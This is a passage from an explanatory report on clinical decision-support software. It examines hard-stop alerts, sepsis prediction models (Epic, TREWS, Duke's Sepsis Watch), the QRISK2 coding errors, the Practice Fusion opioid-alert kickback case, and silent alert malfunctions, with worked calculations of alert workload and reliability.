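The wider evidence is somewhat more favorable. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of kidney injury and less use of anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys, but not with lower mortality.

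Even in-person advice from a specialist may not be enough to limit kidney injury. Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, used a machine-learning score to find 180 patients at risk before their creatinine rose. A kidney specialist saw half of them, wrote recommendations and spoke with the treating team within six hours. Their peak creatinine was no lower than that of the usual-care group. Treating teams fully followed only 41% of the specialists' advice on drugs, fluids and blood pressure support, compared with 68% in the usual-care group. That comparison is rough, because only seven usual-care patients had a consultation, and they already had kidney injury or abnormal blood salts. Teams may have had some reason to treat the early advice as less urgent, since only 16% of patients in the trial developed moderate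 or severe injury.

Churpek and colleagues compare their result with two larger trials. In one, with 4,003 patients, a kidney team sent personal recommendations to the treating doctors, who followed about a third of them, and outcomes did not improve. In the other, published in 2025, researchers used a urine test to select 1,180 patients at risk after surgery and assigned half of them to a care bundle. Adherence was 47% in that group and 5% under usual care, and the rates of moderate or severe kidney injury were 14.4% and 22.3%. This trial selected patients with a urine test rather than a pop-up in a chart, but the large difference in care between its two groups is a plausible reason for its success.

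### When a hard stop is still defensible

Hard stops may still be useful despite the delays in Pennsylvania. The Yale review of 32 articles that TechTarget reports found hard stops more effective than softer alerts in three of the four studies that compared them directly. Individual studies linked hard stops to fewer allergic reactions to drugs and fewer preventable clots in trauma patients, but no study compared adverse events under the two kinds of alert. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. It also noted the delays in Strom's trial and a rise in surgical infections after one hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery.

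The case for a block depends on how often the blocked order is right and how much a delay costs. Write *q* for the share of blocked orders that were right for the patient, *D* for the average harm from delaying one of these, and *H* for the average harm from letting a wrong order through. Compared with no check at all, a block that stops every wrong order helps patients overall if

(1 − *q*)*H* > *qD*.

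If 2 in 100 blocked orders are correct, the block does net harm only when delaying a correct order is more than 49 times as harmful as carrying out a wrong one. If 30 in 100 are correct, the threshold falls to a little over twice as harmful. Daily methotrexate for arthritis is close to the ideal case for a hard stop, because the order is almost always a mistake and the patient can safely wait for a pharmacist. Warfarin with the antibiotic was a harder case, because some patients needed both drugs and could not safely wait for either.

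A narrow rule keeps *q* small and blocks rare. In one study in the Yale review, the researchers thought clinicians probably accepted the blocks because they were rare.

A fast exception reduces *D*, but the fastest routes are also the easiest to abuse. Some users in the reviewed studies appeared to enter false data to avoid a block. Doctors could have done the same with the Pennsylvania pop-up by claiming to be preventing *Pneumocystis* in any patient, which would also have left a false reason in the record. A phone call lets a second person question the order, but only if somebody is available to answer, even at night. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examined a quicker option at a Japanese hospital, where physicians could override drug-interaction alerts with a password.

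Monitoring shows whether the guesses about *q* and *D* were right. Patient Safety Solutions' *How Are Alerts in Ambulatory CPOE Doing* (2021) recommends checking every new alert, including for unintended consequences, after one, three and six months. This schedule is too slow for a block on urgent treatment, where a delay of three days can be dangerous. The Pennsylvania board caught the problem because it reviewed individual cases as they occurred.

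Monitoring also has to cover each hospital separately. In the Yale trial, the safety board's analyses pooled all hospitals, and the formal halfway analysis came before the two non-teaching hospitals had enrolled anyone. For a later trial, Wilson planned a separate safety analysis at the non-teaching hospitals, as he explains in *Researchers and IRBs Reconsider Minimal Risk After Trial Results*.

Hospitals face much less pressure to do any of this when they simply switch on an alert. Wilson finds it strange that a hospital may use an alert on patients without real oversight, while researchers may be unable to test the same alert rigorously. Strom told HealthExec that regulators make sure drugs do more good than harm, and perhaps should require the same of companies that sell hospital software.

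## Three hospital sepsis warning systems

An alert for sepsis has a better chance of helping patients than the Yale alert for kidney injury had, because sepsis has a standard treatment that works best when it starts early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that each hour of delay is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. But sepsis is hard to recognize in time because its early symptoms are vague. Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), says clinicians still miss many patients.

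Three sepsis warning systems differ in who checks the alerts. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of the record system that UCSF used, shows a risk score to the doctors and nurses treating the patient. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, prompts the treating clinician to evaluate the patient and then confirm or dismiss the alert. At Duke University Hospital, dedicated nurses screen the alerts from Sepsis Watch and phone the doctor about patients who may need treatment.

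### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018. It combines weighted facts from the patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, largely because of Epic's own accuracy figures.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with what happened to 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of their 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019.

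The researchers first measured discrimination, meaning how well the score separates patients with sepsis from the rest. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic's documents and earlier studies had given 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

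Michigan Medicine had chosen an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. At that threshold, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%), and 843 of these involved sepsis. Its sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value 12%.

Clinicians gave 660 of the 843 patients antibiotics on time, which the researchers defined as before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. An alert might have helped the other 183, but staff would have had to review about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

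The 183 are 7% of all patients with sepsis, not 7% of the patients whom clinicians missed, as some accounts say. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, 60% of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed still received timely antibiotics, so about 680 did not. Adding the 183 gives roughly 870 patients with late or no antibiotics, of whom the model flagged 21%. The model was therefore less sensitive among these patients, who most needed a warning, than among patients with sepsis in general.

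Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, traced part of the problem to how Epic defined sepsis during development. Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognize and when.

The data that go into the score may have the same flaw. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and drugs, the orders enter the record and can raise the score. Michigan researchers said in 2024 that they suspected the model's data contained such traces of clinicians' suspicion. Dutta and colleagues report that the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the researchers counted only scores from before treatment began. A doctor who sees a high score after ordering antibiotics may take it as independent confirmation, much as the nurse at UCSF took the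 earlier approvals as evidence that the dose was right.

### Epic's reply and the revised model

Epic disputed the Michigan findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the analysis hypothetical and said hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net," while a higher one would suit attending physicians and nurses. Epic also said that in real use the model would probably have found 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. It rejected the charge of secrecy, saying customers can see the formula and its inputs.

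Changing the alert threshold would not resolve the main criticism, because the AUC is calculated across all thresholds. Raising it would also have lowered the sensitivity, which was already only 33%. But Epic was right that the threshold should depend on who reviews the alerts. Thirty-eight reviews for each patient with late treatment might be reasonable for a nurse whose whole job is to look for such patients, but far too many for a doctor in the middle of a ward round.

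The company also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. Another before-and-after study reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital. Dutta and colleagues warn that this second study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that greater attention to sepsis may have added milder cases. Adding milder cases lowers the death rate even if care stays the same.

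In 2022, Epic released a second version that replaces the single weighted formula with a large set of decision trees. Each hospital can fit the new model to its own past patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Local fitting could help with this variation. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires signs of organ dysfunction along with suspected infection. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition had not existed when it developed the first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*).

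*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The original ran silently in the background, which allowed a comparison of the two on the same patients. The new version was better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new version's positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14%.

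It was also better at identifying sepsis before clinicians did. The researchers assumed that a clinician had recognized possible sepsis at the first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a test for lactate, a chemical that rises in severe illness. When they used only scores from before that order, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Among patients whom the model flagged correctly, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the order, depending on the site.

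These results may somewhat overstate the new version's performance. The study counted sepsis only in patients who received cultures and antibiotics, and clinicians could see the alerts. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help a patient meet the study's definition of sepsis, and the alert then seems to have predicted the case. Recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch to the new version, which suggests that this effect was small. But the hospitals had all used the old alerts before, and those may have had the same effect. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the new version's scores are unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

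Dutta and colleagues avoided the first problem by running the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area, before deciding whether to show it to clinicians. Across 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in 2024, they found an AUC of 0.89. The AUC did not change when they excluded scores from after the first order for cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores from after the first lactate test. Some of the new version's accuracy may therefore still come from clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

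By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organizations still used the original.

### From prevalence to patients reviewed per case

A hospital deciding who should check the alerts needs to know how many patients the reviewers will have to see. The Boston study provides all the numbers needed to calculate this. The model's best-balanced threshold was a score of 9, which gave a sensitivity (*s*) of 82.4% and a false-positive rate (*f*) of 19.3%. The prevalence of sepsis (*p*) was 2.9%.

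Of every 10,000 encounters, 294 involve sepsis, and the model flags 242 of them. It also flags 19.3% of the other 9,706, which adds 1,873 false alarms. Staff therefore have 2,115 patients to review. The positive predictive value is 242/2,115, or 11.4%, and they review 8.7 patients for each true case. In general,

patients reviewed per true case = 1 / positive predictive value = 1 + *f*(1 − *p*) / (*sp*).

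Better sensitivity would barely reduce the number of patients staff review for each case of sepsis. If the model caught every case and kept the same false-positive rate, staff would still review 7.4 patients per case. To reach two patients per case at the present sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 19.3% to 2.5%. Raising the threshold alone cannot achieve this, because the positive predictive value never rose above 50%, even at scores that few patients reached.

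The table shows the same calculation for several evaluations of Epic's model, with each hospital encounter counted once. The evaluations used different definitions of sepsis, so the first row is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Version and patients | Prevalence | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Positive predictive value | Patients reviewed per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Michigan, 2018–19 | 7% | 33% | 17% | 12% | 8 |
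| Revised, Michigan, 2024–25 | 4% | 60% | 17% | 13% | 8 |
| Revised, MetroHealth in Cleveland | 2% | 60% | 4% | 20% | 5 |
| Revised, Mass General Brigham, all patients | 3% | 82% | 19% | 11% | 9 |
| Revised, Mass General Brigham, admitted from the emergency department | 10% | 69% | 32% | 20% | 5 |

The last two rows show that the false-positive rate can be higher among sicker patients, whereas the simple sepsis example at the start kept it the same when the software moved to a unit with more sepsis. In Boston, 10% of the patients admitted from the emergency department had sepsis, so with an unchanged sensitivity and false-positive rate, staff would review about 3 patients per case. The actual number was 5.1, even though the researchers had raised the threshold to 18 for this group. Patients ill enough to be admitted often have fast pulses and abnormal blood tests without having sepsis, and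 the model flagged 32% of the admitted patients without it.

The same effect makes the overall AUC of 0.89 overstate how well the system would work for a ward doctor. Two-thirds of the encounters in Boston were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Hardly any of these patients had sepsis, and they are comparatively easy to tell apart from septic patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

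The workload also depends on the definition of sepsis. Under two other definitions, the positive predictive value in Boston was 6.8% (Medicare's, for quality reporting) and 5.9% (the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's, for surveillance). Staff would review about 15 or 17 patients per case. Healthcare Innovation reports that the Michigan researchers also estimated 15 for the original model, with one alert per patient. But their counts of flagged patients give 8.

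In all of these figures, a prediction counts as correct if the patient develops sepsis at any time during the hospital stay. A nurse responding to an alert wants to know whether the patient will develop sepsis soon, which the model predicts much less accurately. At the four health systems, Wong, Currey and colleagues found 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but those that remained would be no more accurate.

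Clinical staff may respond to this many alerts much as doctors respond to drug alerts. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a major health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

### TREWS and prompt confirmation

TREWS also alerts the treating clinician, but it prompts her to record a judgment. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 20 clinicians who used TREWS at a 285-bed community hospital in 2018 and 2019. The hospital had previously used a fixed rule that triggered a pop-up whenever a patient met two criteria for body-wide inflammation, such as a fever and a fast pulse, and one for organ dysfunction.

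With TREWS, the clinician evaluates the patient and confirms or dismisses the suspicion of sepsis. The hospital can then distinguish alerts that a doctor dismissed from alerts that nobody opened. A recorded answer does not prove that the doctor thought about the alert, since the resident and pharmacist at UCSF also responded to theirs. But the hospital can compare the recorded time and decision with what later happened to the patient.

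Roy Adams and colleagues made this comparison in a 2022 paper in *Nature Medicine*. Of the patients they followed at two academic and three community hospitals, 6,877 met the criteria for sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, reports that mortality in the study was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), after adjustment for differences between patients. The relative reduction was 18.7%, which implies mortality of roughly 14.3% with prompt confirmation and 17.6% without it. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it would save about one life for every 30 patients.

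The study cannot show that prompt confirmation improved survival, because nobody randomly assigned patients to prompt or late confirmation. Clinicians decided when to respond, and their reasons may also have affected survival. A doctor might respond quickly to a textbook case of pneumonia that antibiotics will probably cure, but late when a patient has advanced cancer and confusing symptoms, or when three other patients are deteriorating.

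An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose half of the patients become ill on quiet shifts and 13% of them die, the other half become ill on busy shifts and 19% of them die, and the alert does not change any patient's outcome. Clinicians confirm 80% of alerts promptly on quiet shifts and 30% on busy ones. Mortality is then 14.6% among patients with prompt confirmation and 17.7% among the others. This 3-point gap comes entirely from staffing and is almost as large as the one in the study.

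Adjustment removes such a gap only if the researchers have measured its cause. The record includes age, blood pressure and laboratory results, but often not how busy the doctor was or how obvious the infection looked from the bedside. If clinicians responded fastest to the patients who looked sickest, the bias would run the other way and the study would understate the benefit.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* overstates the evidence when it calls the TREWS study a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality." The commentary suggests that involving clinicians in the design was a major reason TREWS did better than Epic's model, though it acknowledges that the systems also differ in their data, prediction targets and hospital support. A trial that randomly shows or hides the alert, as the Yale kidney trial did, would separate the effect of TREWS from the effects of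 whatever led clinicians to respond quickly, but it would not show which part of the design was responsible.

In April 2026, the FDA cleared a sepsis flag from Bayesian Health, the company behind TREWS, for sale in the United States as a medical device. The software analyzes 115 items from the patient's record, such as test results, medications and main complaint, and displays the words "Sepsis Risk High" with a summary of factors that may have contributed. The clearance covers adults in the emergency department or in hospital, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. Sepsis ImmunoScore, a product cleared earlier, is only for patients whose doctor suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture.

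According to the clearance, clinicians should not rely on the flag alone to decide that a patient has sepsis or is at risk of it. They therefore remain responsible for review. The list of contributing factors gives them something to check, but it does not give them more time for the review.

### Sepsis Watch and the nurses who screen alerts

The clinicians on Duke's project moved the first check of sepsis alerts from the treating clinicians to nurses on the rapid response team, which the hospital calls when a patient is getting worse. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* reports that experience with an earlier alert at Duke had suggested that frontline staff with alert fatigue might be the wrong people to receive another one.

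*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, a qualitative study of the program, describes how Duke's team used data from 42,000 hospital stays to develop a deep learning model, which finds patterns on its own. Every hour, the model estimates the chance that a patient will meet Duke's definition of sepsis within the next four hours. A nurse uses a web application to review the patients at risk and phones the doctor about those who may need treatment, and the doctor makes the final decision.

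Before and during that call, the nurse has to find out whether the doctor has already started antibiotics and whether something else, such as a recent operation, explains the abnormal readings. She also has to interrupt a doctor who did not ask for her opinion and present a risk estimate that neither of them can trace to a written rule, for a patient she may not have seen. The ethnographers Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, who studied Sepsis Watch, called this work repair. In their account, the new tool disrupted the hospital's routines and lines of authority, and the nurses' skill in dealing with people made it usable.

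The Boston figures can illustrate what a screening nurse contributes. Of 10,000 patients, the model flags 242 with sepsis and 1,873 without it. If a nurse passes on 90% of the true cases and 20% of the false alarms, doctors get 593 calls, 218 of them about patients with sepsis. The positive predictive value rises from 11% to 37%, and doctors assess 2.7 patients per true case instead of 8.7. This gives them much better reason to answer the calls.

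The nurse still reviews all 2,115 patients, so the hospital has moved most of the work without removing it. Duke's emergency department has about 80,000 visits a year. If a model flagged 21% of them, as Epic's did in Boston, a nurse would have about 46 patients a day to review. At ten minutes each, including any calls, that would take nearly eight hours. A large hospital can pay for this, but a small one may have no nurse to spare, especially at night.

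Another hospital system, COMPOSER, leaves the first check to the nurses already caring for the patient. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* explains that emergency doctors may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and can miss an alert that appears only in an open chart, while nurses open charts often. The nurses passed about 55% of alerts to physicians, and these patients were more likely to receive timely antibiotics. The study reported lower mortality and suggested timely antibiotics as a possible reason. But the nurses presumably passed on alerts for the patients who looked most likely to have sepsis, and doctors might have treated many of them promptly anyway.

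In a randomized project that Wong, Currey and colleagues cite, MetroHealth sent its emergency department warning to both prescribers and pharmacists, and patients received antibiotics sooner. A pharmacist who knows that an order is probably coming can prepare the drug, so a second recipient can speed up treatment as well as screen out false alarms.

Screening also creates a new way to miss a patient. In the example, the nurse dismisses the alerts for 24 of the 242 patients with sepsis whom the model found, and sensitivity drops from 82% to 74%. The treating doctor may never learn of the alert, and could take the absence of a call as a sign that the patient is safe. A hospital that uses screening nurses therefore needs to follow up the patients whose alerts they dismissed as well as those they phoned about.

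## Faults built into the software: QRISK2 and Practice Fusion

A nurse can check a false sepsis alarm against the patient in front of her, but in two other cases the software's output was wrong or skewed and looked normal. Coding errors in a British record system may have distorted the QRISK2 heart-risk scores of up to 270,000 patients. In the United States, an opioid manufacturer paid Practice Fusion, a record-system company, for an alert meant to increase sales of the manufacturer's drugs.

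### QRISK2 in SystmOne

QRISK2 estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. British general practitioners (GPs) use it to decide whom to treat before heart disease develops. In 2016, national guidance recommended offering statins, which lower cholesterol, to people whose risk exceeded 10% if lifestyle changes did not work or were unsuitable. Some people with moderately high blood pressure qualified for drug treatment at a risk of 20%.

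ClinRisk developed the calculator, and TPP built it into its record system, SystmOne, where it could fill in its fields from the codes that GPs use to record diagnoses. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), QRISK2 used the Read 2 coding scheme and SystmOne used CTV3, so TPP had to match the two. TPP said that the tool already lacked some codes before integration, and that mistakes in the matching made the problem worse.

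Suppose a woman has a condition that raises her risk by 40%, but the calculator doesn't recognize the condition's code. It shows a risk of 8% when the correct figure is 11.2%. Her GP has no reason to doubt the 8% figure and does not offer a statin. A wrongly matched code could also add a condition that a patient does not have and lead to unnecessary treatment.

In its notice on the investigation, the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA, 2016), confirmed that the errors could make scores too high or too low, and called the overall risk to patients low. According to NHS England's letter to practices, reprinted in Pulse as *In full*, scores since 2009 might be wrong if the software had filled in the fields. They were unaffected if the GP had cleared the form and typed in the data, or had used the online version.

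TPP said that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. This is not a count of people harmed. Most errors were small, and the main danger was to patients whose score fell on the wrong side of a treatment threshold.

According to Management in Practice, the MHRA learned of the problem on April 26, 2016 and wrote to practices on May 11. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that TPP then disabled the calculator on the regulator's orders. GP leaders told the magazine that pop-ups had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before that, which is hard to reconcile with NHS England's account that TPP identified the errors in April. The pop-ups did not show which patients had the affected codes, so GPs had to decide for themselves which scores to distrust.

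By June 9, TPP had fixed the calculator and could give practices lists of patients to review. First priority went mainly to people not taking statins whose score had been below 20% and was now 20% or higher. The lists also included people on statins whose new score was below 10%.

The reviews could not fully undo the errors. The new scores used current data, so a higher score might simply mean the patient was older. Statins had also lowered the cholesterol of patients who took them, so it was impossible to know what their correct score would have been without treatment. NHS England suggested that GPs explain this uncertainty and let patients choose between continuing the drug and a trial without it.

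A paid review program ran from February to October 2017. Pulse reports that practices received £6.50 per patient, which would come to about £1.7 million if they reviewed everyone affected. According to NHS England (2017), TPP agreed to make a payment in recognition of the extra work.

### The pain alert in Practice Fusion

Practice Fusion gave doctors' offices its record system for free and earned part of its revenue by selling alerts to drug companies. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which the company agreed was true, describes its dealings with an opioid manufacturer referred to as "Pharma Co. X." The manufacturer sold extended-release opioids, which are highly addictive and suitable only for severe, long-lasting pain that other treatments cannot control.

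The two companies first discussed a tool to screen patients for risks such as past substance abuse, but did not pursue it. By 2015, doctors were prescribing lower doses of opioids, and Practice Fusion offered an alert that could "influence provider behavior." Its targets included patients who had never taken opioids and patients on short-acting ones. An internal model predicted that the manufacturer would gain 2,777 patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in opioid revenue. An employee told colleagues to leave the predicted return out of the written proposal and explain it in person.

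The manufacturer agreed to pay $959,700, of which $815,100 was for work on the alert and the rest for a study of past data. Its marketing staff suggested changes to the draft, including a mention of extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain or prescribing these drugs, approved the addition.

The alert went live in July 2016 and had three parts. The first prompted the clinician to record a pain score from 0 to 10. The second suggested a longer questionnaire if the patient had chronic pain or at least two recent scores of 4 or more. The third called for a follow-up plan and offered a menu of nine entries, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)."

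The menu left the decision to doctors but steered them by presenting extended-release opioids as one ordinary choice among several, even for patients with moderate pain or no previous opioid use. Someone with a sprained ankle one month and an unrelated backache the next could qualify. National guidelines published while the alert was being developed recommended that doctors prefer other treatments for chronic pain and start with a short-acting opioid if they prescribed one. Staff at both companies had read these guidelines but did not build them into the alert.

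The alert fired more than 230 million times, or roughly 230,000 times a day, before it ended in the spring of 2019. Clinicians who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. This comparison cannot show how many prescriptions the alert caused, because the alert fired for patients in pain, and clinicians with many such patients would prescribe more opioids anyway.

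The criminal case concerned a kickback and did not depend on that number. US law prohibits soliciting payment for recommending products that federal health programs may pay for. Practice Fusion admitted that it had sought and received such a payment, and that the purpose was to increase opioid sales. In January 2020, it agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations, some of which concerned alerts that other drug companies had helped design. Prosecutors deferred two felony charges on condition that the company comply with the agreement. The US Department of Justice called the case the first criminal action against a vendor of electronic health records.

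### Why clinicians could not find these faults

A GP could have exposed a wrong QRISK2 score by retyping the patient's data into a separate calculator, but the built-in one was meant to save that work. Each practice had a hundred affected patients over about seven years, or about 14 a year shared among several doctors, and some scores were too high while others were too low. A doctor who noticed an odd result could easily attribute it to the limits of risk prediction, since national guidance described every score as only an estimate.

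Doctors using Practice Fusion were better placed, because they could judge whether a patient needed an extended-release opioid. Careful review could stop an unsuitable prescription, but it could not reveal that drug marketers had helped write the menu. The two companies had planned the alert as an "unbranded" message. It also resembled a real federal quality measure of whether doctors assess pain and plan follow-up, so it did not look unusual on the screen.

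More time or authority would not have helped clinicians catch either fault, because the evidence was in a table of codes, a company's contracts and emails, or a pattern across thousands of patients. Prictor (2022), in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, finds that legal risk in Australia still centers on the clinician's duty to intercept flawed recommendations.

### How common silent malfunctions are

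Faults can also arise in software that once worked. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They found the first by accident, when one of the researchers was demonstrating a reminder to test thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. The reminder did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it.

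More than three years earlier, someone had changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099 without updating the reminder. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients got no reminders, but nobody could have noticed for the first year because the reminder applied only after a year of treatment. The researchers estimated that 9,774 of 33,293 expected reminders never fired.

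The team then plotted the daily totals for all 201 active alerts. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped for 850 days, while the equivalent reminders for other ages kept working. Someone had added conditions about sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by mistake, and left their values blank, so no child could meet them. The researchers estimated about 177,000 missed alerts, though one child could account for several.

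Users reported the other two malfunctions almost immediately because they produced too many alerts. After a software upgrade, for example, the system recommended mammograms and Pap smears for a healthy two-month-old boy. Clinicians are much less likely to report an alert that never appears. A doctor who relies on the lead-test reminder may take its absence to mean that the child's test is up to date, which is an error of omission.

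Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, and 11 reported four or more a year. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The respondents were volunteers from a professional mailing list, so these figures are not national rates.

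In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2017) collected 68 cases from 14 US sites. Alerts fired when they should not have in 33 cases and failed to fire when they should have in 18. The true share of missing alerts is probably higher, since users had reported 37 of the 68 cases and tend to notice false alarms. In 37 cases, the alert had never worked correctly. One flu vaccination reminder stayed off in two separate years because the person responsible for switching it on was on leave.

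### Checks before and after installation

Each of these faults calls for a check that an individual clinician cannot perform.

| Check | Who can do it | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the installed software with a trusted version | The supplier, with the developer of the formula | Missing or mismatched codes, as in QRISK2 |
| Record every change and retest existing rules | The hospital's software team, with the supplier | The amiodarone and lead failures |
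| Disclose who paid for an alert and who edited it | The supplier, with a regulator able to demand documents | The marketing purpose of the pain alert |
| Compare total alerts and prescriptions with what is expected | The hospital or supplier, with independent oversight | Alerts that stop, and shifts in prescribing |

Validation after installation means entering the same patients into both versions and comparing the results. A small random sample can easily miss a fault that affects few patients. If it affects a share *r* of patients, then

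chance that *n* random test patients all miss the fault = (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If the fault affects 1 patient in 50, a test of 20 patients misses it 67% of the time, and a test of 150 misses it 5% of the time. Choosing at least one test patient for every relevant code is more reliable. That requires ClinRisk's knowledge of which diagnoses count and TPP's knowledge of how SystmOne records them.

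Version control, a reliable record of who changed what and when, would have made the lead failure easier to trace. The Boston hospital required staff to log changes by hand, but the log listed no changes to that rule since 2006. The hospital also had an automatic log, but it was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find the added conditions. They recommend that someone other than the rule's author test both new and existing rules after any related change.

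Disclosure has to cover more than the contract. Practice Fusion's contract named the manufacturer as the source of funding, but it also included promises to follow national guidelines and not to encourage use of the manufacturer's products. Only internal emails and the marketers' edits made the commercial purpose clear. According to Practice Fusion's parent company, Veradigm (2020), the 2020 settlement required an outside organization to oversee Practice Fusion for three years and a compliance program to review all sponsored decision support. Disclosure rules for certified record systems apply to more companies than the settlement does.

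Monitoring total output can reveal a missing alert that no user reports. One hospital in the 2017 collection lost its connection to an outside service that checked imaging orders. Nobody complained, but automated monitoring detected that a rule which normally fired more than 1,000 times a day had stopped firing.

Partial failures are harder to detect. If a rule should fire *N* times in some period, and each alert is independent of the others, chance alone typically moves the total by about √*N*. A loss of a share *d* of the alerts exceeds three times this variation when

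*N* > 9/*d*².

The amiodarone reminder lost 29% of its alerts overall, so *N* must be at least 107. At about 28 expected alerts a day, four days of data would be enough to detect a sudden loss of that size. But this loss built up over years, so a monitor comparing each week with the previous one would probably have missed it. Comparing the reminders with the number of patients taking amiodarone would have worked better.

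Monitoring also depends on what the people reading the results want. Practice Fusion tracked prescribing, and in December 2016 told the manufacturer that clinicians were shifting toward extended-release opioids. It also reported that fewer patients improved on these drugs than on any other treatment it compared, although patients in the worst pain may have been more likely to receive them. A lawyer for the manufacturer considered pausing the program because it had not had a proper legal review. The program continued, and the materials Practice Fusion then supplied for the review did not explain the program's commercial purpose.

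Wright and colleagues hold health care organizations ultimately responsible for the alerts they use, but want suppliers to provide the monitoring tools. In a later study by the same group, experts agreed on 47 practices for preventing malfunctions. Circle Informatics' *Best practices for preventing CDS malfunctions* (2018) acknowledges that not every organization has the staff and money for all of them. A small GP practice could hardly have audited SystmOne's code tables, so responsibility for checking them falls to the supplier and the regulator.

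Some suppliers may decide the risk is not worth taking. Ardens, a British company that makes add-ons for GP record systems, considered building a calculator for QRISK2's successor that would work inside the record. In *QRISK3 calculator*, the company cites the 2016 incident as a reason for caution about complex calculations based on coded data.

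## Artificial intelligence in mammography and colonoscopy

A radiologist reading a mammogram (a breast X-ray) can check the software's output more easily than the GPs could check their faulty QRISK2 scores, because the image is on her screen. Yet in experiments, radiologists often followed wrong suggestions and overlooked cancers that the software had not marked. A Swedish trial got better results with software that also decides how many radiologists read each image.

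### Cancers without a mark

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which US law regulates as a medical device, marks suspicious areas on an image for a clinician to examine. The marks can help a radiologist find a tumor she would have overlooked, but she may also miss a tumor because the software did not mark it, which is called an error of omission.

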